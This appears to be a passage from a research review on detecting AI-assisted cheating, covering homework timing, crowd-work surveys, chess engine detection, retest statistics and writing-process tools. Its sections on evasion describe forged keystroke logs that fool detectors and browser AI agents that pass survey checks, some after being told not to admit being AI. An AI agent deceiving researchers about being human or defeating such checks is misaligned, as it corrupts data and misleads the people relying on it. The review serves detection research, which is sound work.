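One interview in the study shows how a wrong label could go uncounted. The contestant had spoken out against AI cheating and was later labeled an AI user by volunteer reviewers who keep a public database of cheaters. In a follow-up, the contestant admitted borrowing ideas from classmates in a school computer lab but denied using AI, called the label "unlucky but reasonable", and opened a new account instead of appealing. If the denial is true, the contestant broke the rules but the label was wrong, and appeal records would not include the mistake. The volunteers did remove another group of false positives after finding that reviewers had treated an ordinary coding idiom as a sign of AI.

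Even if the low reported risk were exact, it would not support sanctions based on timing, because it applies to the platforms' whole process of similarity checks, planted prompts, manual review and reports from other users.

### Time spent on programming homework

Homework platforms can compare a student's times across many short tasks. Beal, Leung and colleagues (2025), in *Tapping into Student Behavior Insights to detect struggle in CS programming assignments*, examined 73 students in an introductory Java course with 44 programming exercises, each designed to take a beginner 15 to 30 minutes. They work for zyBooks, which makes the online textbook and the monitoring feature they describe. The feature shows time spent, test runs, submissions and the share of characters pasted.

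One student finished 22 of the 44 exercises in a minute or less and received full credit on all but two of the 44. The exercises were meant to take much longer, but the student could have written the programs elsewhere and pasted them in. Beal and colleagues doubt this because the student often had to fix errors in the pasted code, which suggests that nobody had tested it. The student also once pasted an exercise's instructions into the program by mistake, presumably after copying them to give to a chatbot. Both clues come from the edit history, and the short times would have been ambiguous without it.

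Checking only time spent would have missed a more common pattern. In 104 cases, involving 39 of the 73 students, a student worked for 5 to 15 minutes without fully solving the exercise, then pasted in code that completed it. These students averaged 16 minutes, within the intended range. By the time they submitted, 95.5% of the characters they had entered were pasted. Beal and colleagues inferred that the code came from AI based on signs such as long explanatory comments, which the students usually deleted, but had no independent confirmation.

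The system also flagged a student for taking too long and for running and submitting the code too often, though Beal and colleagues regarded the student as entirely honest. On one exercise, the student spent 37 minutes and pasted only once, to move a line. Beal and colleagues suspect that most of the class had used outside sources, which made honest work look unusual.

This is plausible because the system defines unusual times using the quartiles, the times within which a quarter and three quarters of the class finish. In the usual version of the method, a time is an outlier if it is below the lower quartile or above the upper one by more than 1.5 times the difference between them. If a quarter of a class finishes within 10 minutes and three quarters within 20, the limits are −5 and 35 minutes. With these limits, the rule could never flag anyone for speed, but it would flag a student who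 took 37 minutes. If AI use brings the quartiles down to 2 and 10 minutes, the upper limit falls to 22 minutes, and many more honest students would exceed it. An instructor could avoid this problem by calculating the quartiles from a supervised class or from years before chatbots, though the exercises would have to be the same.

### Paid online work

Since 2023, researchers have tried to measure AI use among the people they pay to answer surveys or do small tasks. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky and colleagues (2023) had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk summarize abstracts of medical papers. Using keystroke data and a text classifier trained for the task, they estimated that workers had used a language model for 33 to 46% of the summaries.

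A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), repeated the task with 168 workers on the research platform Prolific. The classifier labeled 55% of summaries as AI-written when the worker had copied text and 9% when the worker had not. Since 53% of workers copied text, this works out to about a third of all summaries. The classifier did not use the copying data, so their agreement is some evidence that both reflect real AI use.

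Summarizing is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot, so these figures are weak evidence about other tasks. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a short survey on privacy and drones and logged timing, tab switches, mouse activity, keystrokes and pasting. In the basic version of the survey, they suspected AI use in 8% of 50 responses on Prolific and 84% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. They suspected no AI use in another Prolific group, which they had asked not to use it. Copying and pasting were among the most useful signs. Xu and Malkin did not know who had used AI, and much work on Mechanical Turk was already poor before chatbots, which may have inflated the 84%.

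Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) had direct evidence of AI use in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They collected chat histories and submission records donated by 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and matched the two by time. An AI model classified whether ChatGPT had helped with an answer during each of 712,930 submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026. It classified 1.00% of them as assisted, and the rate did not rise detectably over the period. This count misses help from other chatbots, and 76.5% of the workers used another AI service more than once a month. However, weekly ChatGPT users probably rely on AI more than other workers do.

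Sehgal and colleagues found that assisted submissions tended to last longer than others. Because they compared submissions across different studies, this does not mean that ChatGPT slows people down, as a long survey also gives a worker more occasions to ask a chatbot something. But a rule that flagged unusually quick work would probably have missed much of the assistance. In 40% of the assisted submissions, the worker had only one exchange with ChatGPT. In the rest, the time between the first and last messages was typically 29% of the time spent on the submission.

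AI may also save less time than examiners expect. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), 1,001 people did simple tasks under a hidden timer, either alone or with a chatbot they had to consult at least once. Another 600 people predicted the results and overestimated the benefits of AI.

Researchers rarely seem to act on assisted work, even when they might want to. They approved payment for 99.6% of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found. These included all 60 submissions that had a payment decision and whose instructions had forbidden AI. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed researchers who use crowd workers. Of these, 44 had noticed workers using AI, and the signs they mentioned most were in the text, such as an AI-like style. About half of the assisted submissions on Prolific involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which have no style to examine.

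Behavioral traces could in principle fill this gap, but this is difficult when only 1% of submissions are assisted. Suppose a rule catches 80% of assisted submissions and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones. Among 100,000 submissions, 1,000 of them assisted, it would flag 800 correctly and 990 wrongly, so fewer than half of its flags would be right. If a third of the submissions were assisted, as in the summarizing tasks, about 98% of its flags would be right. Platforms therefore need to know how common assistance is on a task before they can interpret a flag.

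Looking at a worker's whole record may work better. Of the 408 workers, 21 accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, and excluding them lowered the overall rate from 1.00% to 0.40%. Sehgal and colleagues recommend combining quality signals from many studies to find such workers, since a sign too weak to justify rejecting one survey might be persuasive if it recurred in a hundred.

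## Comparing a person's skill across settings

An examiner can also use a long record of someone's results to estimate what the person would probably score next without help, then measure how far the actual result exceeds that estimate.

Chess is a good place to start because it rates its players and has had to deal with strong computer help for much longer than schools have. In the Elo rating system, a player's expected score in a game is

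expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where d is the player's rating minus the opponent's. A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A 200-point advantage is worth about 75% of the points, according to the slides *Fraught Issues in Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*. Codeforces ratings work in a similar way.

To judge whether a surplus is more than luck, the examiner divides it by the standard deviation of the score:

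z = (actual score − expected score) / standard deviation.

Suppose a player rated 1,900 meets nine opponents rated 2,100 and scores 6 points. The expected score is 0.24 per game, or 2.16 in total. If none of the games can end in a draw, the standard deviation is √(9 × 0.24 × 0.76) = 1.28, so z is (6 − 2.16) / 1.28 = 3.0. On a normal distribution, about 1 honest player in 740 would do that well by luck.

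The exact probability of winning six or more of the nine games is about 1 in 120, much higher than the normal distribution gives, because nine games are too few for that approximation to be accurate. The z-score also depends on how often players draw. If they draw 30% of their games, the standard deviation falls to 0.98 and the same 6 points give a z-score of 3.9.

### Judging moves instead of results

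Because games are in short supply, Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, analyzes individual moves, and one game contains dozens. He checks how often a player chooses the move ranked best by a chess engine, a program that plays far better than any person. Regan (2025), in *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained*, compares this to counting heads in a series of coin flips. A player rated 2,100 should match the engine Stockfish 16 on about 50 moves in 100, with a standard deviation of about 5. The expected rate is 39% for a player rated 1,400 and 61% for one rated 2,800.

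Regan's system has two stages. A quick screening test, with results available within an hour of the games finishing, scores every player on a scale with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. The full test takes hours of computing per game and adjusts for the positions the player faced. A player who meets many positions with one obvious move will match the engine often. Regan reports that this is the most common finding of the full test, and that players who scored above 65 in screening often turn out to be completely normal. He considers only the full test suitable for judging anyone.

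The International Chess Federation (FIDE) sets thresholds for these scores in its *Fair Play Regulations* (2024). A player with a z-score above 4.25 online or 5.00 in person is presumed to have cheated and must prove their innocence. A score of 2.50 or more can support other evidence. Regan's method is the only one FIDE has approved.

The threshold is lower online because cheating is more common there. Regan puts the share of cheaters at about 1 in 50 online and between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 5,000 in person. The table uses these estimates to calculate the positive predictive value, which also depends on how many cheaters score above the cut-off, an unknown number.

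| Setting and share cheating | Cut-off | Honest players above it | Flagged players who cheated, if all cheaters exceed the cut-off | If one cheater in ten does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online, 1 in 50 | 4.25 | 1 in 94,000 | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| In person, 1 in 10,000 | 4.25 | 1 in 94,000 | 90% | 48% |
| In person, 1 in 10,000 | 5.00 | 1 in 3.5 million | 99.7% | 97% |

FIDE says its online threshold gives odds of about 1,000 to 1 against fair play. That figure is about right only if most cheaters score above 4.25, but the rule is defensible even if fewer do. The table also shows why a cut-off that works online would be unsafe for in-person tournaments.

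These figures are reliable only if honest players' scores follow the bell curve very far from the average, where there are few real cases to check. The slides *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection* describe millions of randomized trials that tested this at all rating levels using artificial "Frankenstein Players". The trials are good evidence that the arithmetic works, but weaker evidence that the model fits a real player whose rating is out of date.

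The method is also weak against people who cheat sparingly. A player who normally matches the engine on half of all moves, and who consults it for one move in ten, would match on about 55 moves in 100, which gives a z-score of 1. At this rate, the average z-score would reach 5.00 only after 2,500 moves, or about 50 long games. FIDE's regulations partly allow for this by accepting video, expert opinion and other circumstances as evidence of online cheating when the statistics are insufficient.

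Oxera's *Computer move?*, an article by an economics consultancy about the limits of such detection, describes another version of Regan's comparison. This version estimates the rating at which someone appears to have played and compares it with their official rating, so the result can be no more reliable than the official rating. Oxera also notes that Chess.com and Lichess, the big online platforms, have not published details of their systems, which makes them hard for outsiders to check.

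### The accusation against Hans Niemann

On September 4, 2022, the five-time world champion Magnus Carlsen lost to the American grandmaster Hans Niemann at the Sinquefield Cup in St. Louis. Carlsen withdrew from the tournament and implied that Niemann had cheated. Niemann admitted to cheating online as a teenager but denied ever cheating in person.

Chess.com alleged in a 72-page document that Hans Niemann had probably cheated in more than 100 online games between 2015 and 2020, according to Morse's CNN report, *Probe says Hans Niemann didn't cheat against Magnus Carlsen in over-the-board match*. Regan found cheating in about 32 to 55 games but still largely endorsed the Chess.com report, according to TIME. This suggests that they disagreed more about how much Niemann had cheated than about whether he had.

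Investigators found no statistical evidence that Niemann had cheated in 13 in-person tournaments over three years. Neither of the two anonymous grandmasters they consulted believed that he had cheated, though one called some of the games "somewhat suspect". In its *Decision on the Magnus Carlsen / Hans Niemann case*, FIDE's disciplinary commission concluded that Niemann had not cheated in person, but that Carlsen had reasonable grounds for suspicion because of the confession and the Chess.com report. It fined Carlsen €10,000 for withdrawing without a valid reason. The parties had settled the related civil lawsuit in August 2023.

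The statistics were strong evidence against regular cheating but weak evidence about any one game. If the 13 tournaments contained about 4,000 moves by Niemann, and he normally matched the engine on 60% of them, engine help on one move in ten would have given a z-score of about 5. A single hint in the game against Carlsen would not have shown up in the statistics.

In a more recent dispute, in July 2026, FIDE announced a two-year ban, half of it suspended, for the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik over public statements about David Navara, the late Daniel Naroditsky and other players. FIDE's commission did not rule on whether his statistical method for detecting cheating was valid, because he had not fully disclosed it. His appeal to the Court of Arbitration for Sport is unresolved. RIA Novosti's *Стала известна дата слушаний в CAS по апелляции Крамника на решение FIDE* (2026) gave December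 4, 2026 as the hearing date.

### Twenty thousand honest entrants

A z-score that would be unusual for one person is likely to occur somewhere in a large group. Suppose 20,000 honest people enter an online contest and the organizers calculate a z-score for each. The expected number of false flags is 20,000 times the chance that one honest person exceeds the cut-off. The table shows this number alongside the share of cheaters caught, assuming outside help raises a cheater's z-score by either 2 or 4.

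| Cut-off | Honest entrants flagged, on average | Chance of flagging at least one | Cheaters caught if help adds 2 | If help adds 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | nearly 100% | 16% | 84% |
| 4 | 0.6 | 47% | 2.3% | 50% |
| 5 | 0.006 | 0.6% | 0.1% | 16% |

Raising the cut-off from 3 to 4 removes almost all the false flags, but it also lets through most people who had modest help. No cut-off avoids both errors. Organizers could use a low cut-off to decide whose submissions to read closely, and a much higher one if they intend to act on the number alone.

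The chance of a false flag grows with each contest a person enters. An honest person has a 0.13% chance of exceeding a z-score of 3 in one contest, but a 2.7% chance of doing so at least once in 20. An accuser who picks the most suspicious contest from someone's history has in effect run many tests and reported only one.

Regan gives similar warnings about chess. Players make close to 100,000 appearances a year in events that award FIDE prizes, so about three appearances should exceed a z-score of 4 by luck. In 2023, his screening of published games gave a score of 75, or five standard deviations above average, to a player rated in the 1400s who won only 4 points out of 9. Someone cheating that heavily would presumably have won more games. Under a bell curve, a score that high would occur only once in 3.5 million attempts, so the raw screening scores probably contain more extreme values than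 the curve predicts. This is another reason not to accuse anyone based on screening.

People who check chess games at home can overestimate how often a player's moves match an engine's. Regan points out that an engine changes its preferred move as it calculates, so a suspicious person may count a match if the engine ranked the player's move first at any moment. They may also notice a run of matching moves and then treat those moves as though they had chosen them in advance.

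### Testing the same person again under supervision

Employers who let applicants take tests at home face the same question with much less data on each person. International guidelines recommend following a high-stakes home test with a second one in a controlled setting, as *Unproctored Internet test verification* notes. Because the second test is usually short, the employer has to allow for the uncertainty in both scores. Guo and Drasgow proposed a statistic for this in 2010:

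z = (home estimate − supervised estimate) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²).

SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two estimates and measure their uncertainty. Suppose an applicant's estimated ability is 1.0 at home, with a standard error of 0.30, and 0 under supervision, with a standard error of 0.45. On the usual scale, this is a drop of one standard deviation in ability. The z-score is 1.0 / 0.54 = 1.85, which is below the 2.33 needed for a 1% false-positive rate, so the test would not flag the applicant.

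Sanz, Luzardo and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Cheating Methods on Unproctored Internet Tests*, tested this formula and four alternatives on 91,000 simulated candidates. They based the simulation on a real English listening test, with 20 questions at home and 10 under supervision. Guo and Drasgow's formula wrongly flagged 1.2% of honest candidates on average. The table shows how often it detected cheating.

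| True ability | Cheating adds 0.5 | Adds 1 | Adds 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 5% | 27% | 93% |
| 0 | 11% | 46% | 95% |
| 1 | 7% | 20% | 46% |

The method reliably catches average and weak candidates who gain a lot, but it misses most small gains. Strong candidates are harder to catch, partly because the test had few questions difficult enough to measure them precisely. For an average candidate who gained 1, the best alternative formula raised the detection rate only from 46% to 48%, so the main limitation seems to be having only ten supervised questions.

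Unlike real people, the simulated honest candidates had exactly the same ability on both occasions. Suppose an applicant has an ability of 0.5 at home but is so nervous under supervision that they perform at 0. Their answers would look exactly like those of someone whose true ability is 0 and who cheated to reach 0.5. The formula would flag this honest applicant 11% of the time, and one whose nerves lowered their performance by a full standard deviation could be flagged 46% of the time. A longer test would make the problem worse, because it would measure the drop more precisely without revealing its cause. A second supervised sitting might help if the nerves wear off.

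Field studies from before chatbots found little cheating. Nye, Do and colleagues, in *Two-step testing in employee selection*, found no evidence of it among 856 job applicants from nine European countries who took a test of perceptual speed. *How often do people really cheat during online pre-employment tests?*, a blog post by the testing company HR Avatar, summarizes a 2014 analysis of more than 4,000 home tests with supervised retests. Its answer to whether employers should worry is "probably not". These findings are a poor guide to current hiring, because perceptual speed tests use quick visual tasks that leave little time to get help, and applicants at the time could not ask a chatbot to answer a reasoning or language question.

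### Homework against exams, and online against on-site

Hao recommends comparing take-home with supervised writing, but this comparison is harder to turn into a z-score because homework and exams do not measure quite the same thing. An instructor first has to know how closely homework marks predict exam marks among honest students. Suppose the correlation is 0.5, and a student is one standard deviation above average on homework but 1.5 below average on the exam. The predicted exam mark is half a standard deviation above average, so the student fell 2.0 standard deviations short of it. Honest students' exam marks would spread around their predicted marks with a standard deviation of about 0.87, so z is about −2.3. About 1 honest student in 100 would fall that far short, or two in a class of 200.

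If many students in the class use AI for homework, homework marks bunch near the top and no longer measure ability well, so the correlation falls and the spread around each prediction widens. A gap that would have stood out in a mostly honest class may then look ordinary. The instructor could use the correlation from earlier years, but only if the assignments and exams have stayed similar. A drop in the correlation may be useful evidence that homework has stopped working as an assessment, though it doesn't identify which students used AI.

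Programming contests have a cleaner supervised setting. According to Pan and colleagues, organizers of the main on-site events search contestants before they enter and run the contest on a network isolated from the internet. They propose checking online results against performance at such events, but did not test how often this would lead to false accusations.

A fair comparison would have to allow for differences between the contests. In the International Collegiate Programming Contest, teams of three share one computer for five hours, so a team's result doesn't measure any one member's skill. The Olympiad for school students is individual, but it has only three problems a day, and its scoring differs from that of Codeforces. Many online contestants never attend an on-site event, and matching those who do to their online accounts raises privacy questions.

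### When the record underrates an honest person

A person can do better than predicted because the prediction was inaccurate, not because they had outside help. The most common innocent cause is probably improvement. A rating summarizes past results, so someone who is learning quickly is better than their rating.

The effect on a test like Regan's can be large. If engine matches rise steadily with rating, a teenager whose real strength is 200 points above her rating would match about 3 more moves per 100 than expected. Over 450 moves, this would add about 1.3 to her average z-score. Her chance of exceeding 2.50, the level at which FIDE allows statistics to support other evidence, would rise from 0.6% to about 12%, and her chance of exceeding 5.00 would rise from 1 in 3.5 million to roughly 1 in 8,000.

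An adult who trains for two years without entering a rated event has the same problem when they return. Ratings may also mean different things in different places. The slides *Cheating Detection and Player Estimation* list young players' growth curves and geographical differences in ratings among the questions that move-based ratings could help answer. A system could correct for both, but only with enough data on similar players.

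New accounts are harder still to judge because they have no past record. In *Enough Is Enough* (2026), the Codeforces user vn4k suggests flagging low-rated accounts that solve a hard problem in under three minutes. An experienced contestant who lost a password and opened a new account could trigger this rule without cheating. vn4k sensibly proposes sending flagged cases to human reviewers instead of banning anyone, and asks for volunteers to measure the rule's false-positive rate on past contests.

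Under FIDE's regulations, a cheating complaint is manifestly unfounded if it rests only on the unsupported assumption that someone is playing too well for their rating.

### AI help from the first day

All these methods depend on a gap between assisted and unassisted results, so they fail when the whole record is assisted. A student who has used a chatbot for every essay since starting university has a consistent record of good essays, and another assisted essay will not stand out.

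In a rating system, the gap closes even for someone who starts using AI later. After each game, the usual update is

new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score),

where K sets how fast ratings move. Take a player of 1,400 strength who begins to use an engine and now plays at 2,000. With K = 20, a common value in chess, and opponents who match the player's current rating, the player gains about 9 points in the first game. After about 80 games the rating has risen to 1,900, and the remaining surplus is small. After that, the inflated rating makes assisted play look normal.

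An examiner could still find the break by comparing current results with the rating from before the rise. Someone who used AI from their first game has no earlier rating. The only useful comparison is then with supervised work, and a student who takes only unsupervised courses or a contestant who plays only online will have none.

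## Tests of deliberate evasion

Most typing experiments used copyists who had no reason to hide their copying, unlike a student who expects an examiner to study the log. A few studies have measured how much accuracy detectors lose when copyists try to disguise what they are doing.

### Forged keystroke logs

Mehta and colleagues tested their detectors on forged logs, which a program generated to accompany AI text. Each forgery imitated either one student's typing or that of typists in general. The table shows the share of forged logs that passed as genuine.

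| Detector | Imitating one student | Imitating typists in general | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 97.3% | 97.2% | 0% |
| CatBoost | 93.3% | 96.8% | 0% |
| TypeNet | 0% | 0% | – |

Without forgery, the two boosting programs had missed between 13% and 26% of assisted typing on the same kind of data, depending on which of the paper's two definitions of error rates applies. TypeNet caught every forgery without retraining. Mehta and colleagues attribute this success to its use of the whole sequence of key presses. But TypeNet also wrongly flagged 28% or 29% of genuine writing, so its resistance to forgery would be of little use to a university.

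Mehta and colleagues retrained the boosting programs with labeled forgeries added to the training data, then tested them on forgeries from the same generator. The miss rate fell to zero, and a plot of the data shows the forgeries as a group clearly separated from the real typing. The programs had evidently found a feature common to this generator's output, which a different generator need not share. Mehta and colleagues warn that their result does not imply robustness to other or more adaptive attacks.

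The programs' results before retraining are the best evidence of how they would handle a new forgery, because they had not yet seen the one they were tested on. Both boosting programs failed almost completely. TypeNet succeeded, which shows that a detector can sometimes catch a forgery it has never seen, but this is one success against one generator. The forgery results also don't include the false-positive rate after retraining, so it is unclear whether the retrained programs flag more honest writers than before.

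*On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection* found much the same weakness. Its forged keystroke timing evaded five classifiers at least 99.8% of the time.

Successful forgeries also make the remaining flags less reliable. Suppose a test catches 80% of assisted essays and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones. Among 1,000 essays, 100 of them assisted, it would flag 80 correctly and 45 wrongly, so 64% of its flags would be right. If half of the assisted essays came with forged logs that passed the test, it would flag 40 correctly and still flag 45 wrongly, so only 47% of its flags would be right.

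### Pasting in pieces and retyping slowly

Davalos and Zhang tested a simpler form of evasion in their simulated delegation sessions, having the simulated writer paste the AI text in pieces. The classifier still caught 82.5% of these sessions, compared with nearly all sessions in which the text was pasted in large blocks. They report a single rate, although it presumably depends on the size of the pieces.

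They also concede that slow retyping would escape measures based on timing alone. But copyists who type slowly still insert and delete little, so measures of editing might catch them.

Disabling pasting can also push people toward cruder evasion. When Xu and Malkin did this in a survey on Mechanical Turk, 7 of the 51 responses had no keystroke record, which had not happened in any other version of the survey. They suspect that these participants interfered with the logging. The missing records were a clue, but they could not show what the participants had done.

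### Is timing tied to meaning harder to fake?

Condrey accepts that forgers can imitate typing rhythm alone. He argues that the Cognitive Load Correlation, which links pauses to the difficulty of the text, is much harder to fake because the right pause depends on what the writer is about to type. Faking it would require a rehearsed performance, which Condrey estimates would take 30 to 60 minutes to prepare for a 1,500-word document, about as long as writing it. Each further essay would add to the work, because the faked habits would have to stay consistent.

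The comparison with writing time looks doubtful. At the pace of the essay writers in Crossley and colleagues' experiment, 1,500 words would take about two hours, and an essay that requires reading takes far longer. But Condrey's estimate includes memorizing the text, and learning 1,500 words in under an hour seems optimistic, though nobody has timed it. The estimate also covers only a person performing by hand. Software has nothing to memorize or rehearse, and Mehta and colleagues suggest that forgeries whose timing depends on the text may be a stronger threat than the ones they tested.

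Condrey offers little experimental support. His AUC of 0.83 combines the results for every attack he tested, so it does not show how well the method does against expert forgers. He also cites the F1 scores above 97% that Mehta and colleagues achieved, but the people they tested were not trying to deceive anyone.

Condrey is probably right that people typing by hand find it harder to fake meaningful pauses than to slow down, but whether this is true of software is an open question. None of these papers tested people who copied an essay while trying to look as if they were composing it, or tested the Cognitive Load Correlation alone against a forger who knew about it. Condrey's suggestion that a faker's pauses would be suspiciously regular is also untested.

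Researchers also disagree about how hard it is to imitate a particular person's typing. Mehta and colleagues think it is difficult enough to discourage students from hiring someone to write for them. Condrey cites a 2013 experiment in which untrained people imitating someone else's typing passed identity checks at least 80% of the time.

### Imitation typing for sale

Students can use software to forge a writing session. Constantin (2026), in *AI cheating tools are winning. Detection isn't the point*, summarizes a New York Times investigation that found TikTok and YouTube full of tutorials for two kinds of tool. One rewrites AI text so that it no longer reads like a chatbot's. The other types the text into a document over several hours, with fake errors and edits. Dana Goldstein reports in The Star's *Student cheating is becoming impossible to detect in an AI era* (2026) that both large technology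 companies and start-ups use social media to promote tools for tricking teachers and detectors.

Some companies sell tools for both detecting and disguising AI text. Jenny Maxwell, who runs education at one that offers teachers a checker, called the race between detection and evasion "ultimately, a dead end."

Advertising shows that there is a market for these tools, but it is weak evidence of how well they work, because sellers have reason to exaggerate. Retraining works best against forgery tools on public sale, because a detector's maker can buy one and generate as many labeled examples as needed. The tool's maker can likewise buy the detector and train against it. A student who pays for such a tool therefore can't know whether a detector has already learned to recognize it.

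These products also make it harder for honest students to defend themselves to a teacher with a long, untidy edit history, because other students can now buy one.

### AI agents that operate a browser

Unlike a chatbot, an AI agent can read a web page, click and type its own answers, so the examiner must again ask whether a human was typing at all. Most of the research concerns online surveys, where agents could collect payments meant for people. According to 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys*, the Dartmouth political scientist Sean Westwood built what he called "an autonomous synthetic respondent" to demonstrate the problem.

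Answers alone reveal little about whether an agent gave them. Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026), in *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, ran three small open models through a survey they had built, for a total of 600 runs. In every run, the models passed the attention checks (questions meant to catch careless respondents) on both main pages. Those pages had 16 questions, and the 600 runs took about three hours, or 18 seconds each. No person could read and answer that fast, so a minimum completion time would have caught agents that the attention checks missed, at least until someone slowed them down.

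The most informative test is by Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried 12 checks on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. The best single check used typing data, including speed, regularity, the number of key presses and the pattern of pasting. The table compares this check with a rule that flags anyone who fails at least one of the five best checks.

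| Who completed the survey | Flagged by typing alone | Flagged by any of five checks |
|---|---|---|
| 211 people, in person | 0% | 2.4% |
| Three commercial agents, working alone | 100% | 100% |
| The same three agents, with a person helping | 63%, 93%, 100% | 67%, 97%, 100% |
| Six custom agents, built without knowledge of the checks | 100% | 100% |
| One custom agent, built with full knowledge of the checks | 0% | 0% (four checks) |

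An observed rate of 0% among 211 people is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 1.7%. The 2.4% may also be slightly too low, because Zhang and colleagues chose the five checks partly for how rarely these same people failed them. They think a flaw in the survey's design may have reduced the detection rates for agents with human help.

The agent that escaped detection shows how much it helps to know the checks. Its designer could test it on the survey repeatedly and improve it each time. Zhang and colleagues did not score it on the fifth check because its designer did not try to evade that check, to avoid breaking web browsers' terms of use. The agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, against 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. They conclude that such agents could not earn money and recommend that researchers keep changing their checks.

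On seven commercial platforms, the share of respondents who failed at least one of the five checks ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on the service that recruits through Mechanical Turk. Some of the respondents who failed were probably people who pasted text or looked up answers.

In Prolific's own test, its detector caught all 125 surveys that five agents completed and flagged none of the 124 that people completed, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* Each agent completed 25 surveys, so the test is weaker evidence about unfamiliar agents than a sample of 125 might seem. Westwood objects that outsiders cannot check the result because Prolific has not given external researchers access to the detector. Prolific says in *Authenticity checks* that it launched the detector in February 2026.

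Prolific's study flagged about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk and under 1% of about 4,800 from 12 other companies. Andrew Gordon, who led the study, doubts that the flagged responses came from modern AI, because they were poor, while the AI agents in his test outperformed people on nearly every measure. He suspects they came from old-fashioned scripts, which are easier to catch.

Completing one survey is also easier than keeping up a false identity. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, point out that the better platforms also check a respondent's identity, device and behavior across many surveys. One of the five researchers works for Prolific, and another used to advise it. Their argument is plausible, but they did not test it, and they call for research that would.

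Agents leave quite different traces. *FP-Agent* (2026) found that typing, scrolling and mouse movement reliably separated seven browsing agents from people and from one another, while the browser's technical details were much less useful. In *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), most agents relied on the keyboard more than the mouse, but one behaved more like a person. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) argued that agents of the time could not fake such traces consistently. The agent that passed Zhang and colleagues' checks shows that this is no longer true of every agent.

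Some agents also admit to AI use or refuse to take part. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin ran three commercial agents on their privacy survey 270 times. One refused every time. The other two completed 63 surveys and admitted to using AI in 61 of them. Asking these two to avoid detection on the basic version of the survey cut their completions from 15 of 20 to 5 of 20, apparently because the request alerted them that the researchers wanted human answers. This protection depends on how companies train their agents. Zhang and colleagues got agents to finish their survey after telling them not to admit to being AI.

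None of these experiments took place in an online course, where several of the obstacles would be weaker. An agent working in a student's account would have the student's real identity and history, so checks on the account would find nothing wrong. Many course sites record submission times but not keystrokes. The $6.23 cost is far too high for a survey that pays $1, but not for a graded test.

### What evasion costs

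The effort needed to avoid detection depends on which trace the examiner has. The table lists the easiest way to evade each one and who the examiner would probably still catch.

| Trace | Cost of evasion | Who is still caught |
|---|---|---|
| Submission times | Waiting before submitting | People in a hurry |
| Edit history | About a quarter of an hour of typing per 1,000 words, or a purchased tool | People who paste whole essays, and most who paste in pieces, if the simulation is realistic |
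| Keystroke log | A rehearsed performance by hand, or a purchased tool | Copyists who type normally, and users of forgeries that the detector has trained on |
| Mouse and typing activity in a browser | Money, and a designer who knows the checks | Commercial agents working alone, and custom agents built without that knowledge |
| Skill across settings | Doing equally well under supervision | People whose supervised work falls far short |

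Most of the work of forging logs or building custom agents falls on the software's developer. Once one developer has found a way past a detector, thousands of students can use it with little extra effort until the detector changes. An experiment in which each person had to devise their own way to evade detection would therefore overstate the detection rate in a class where everyone can buy the same software.

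Every student has to do supervised work personally, and a tool that fakes an edit history is no help in an exam room.

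## Deployed tools and false accusations

Teachers who want to see how a student wrote an essay mostly use ready-made products. These collect much the same records as the experiments did, but they usually show a timeline, some totals and perhaps a few warnings, and leave the judgment to the teacher.

### What the main tools show

Turnitin sells Clarity, an online writing space that records a student's work from the first keystroke to submission. According to Turnitin's guide for instructors, Clarity's Writing Report includes a playback of the writing process, the student's active writing time and a card for each passage pasted from outside. The report can also raise five flags. One appears when pasted words make up more than 50% of the final essay, and another when they make up more than 40% of all the words added during writing. The other three mark writing time that is short for the essay's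 length, writing time that is unusually short for the class, and little revision. The guide gives no cut-offs for these three and no error rate for any of the five.

A student who drafts 1,000 words in Microsoft Word and pastes the finished essay into Clarity could set off all five flags. A teacher might count them as five pieces of evidence, though they all come from one paste. The 40% flag can also go off when the final essay contains no pasted text. If a student pastes in 500 words of lecture notes to work from, types 700 words and then deletes the notes, the pasted words still make up 42% of the 1,200 added.

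Clarity compares a pasted passage with Turnitin's databases, and if it finds no match, the passage's card reads "No source detected". At schools without Turnitin's AI-detection add-on, that label appears both for a paragraph pasted from ChatGPT and for one the student wrote in another program. With the add-on, the cards give AI results only for pasted blocks of 300 words or more.

Students have little chance to notice a misleading record before they submit. Turnitin's *Introduction to the Clarity Assignment* explains that the report does not exist during drafting and appears only on or after the due date. Students can then see it only if the instructor allows it.

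Grammarly Authorship gives students more control. According to Grammarly's *About Authorship*, students using Google Docs or Word turn on the recording themselves and decide whether to share the report. The software has access to the clipboard, so it can distinguish typed text from text copied from a website, a chatbot or an unknown source. The report colors the essay by source and includes a replay of the writing, which students can leave out when they share the report.

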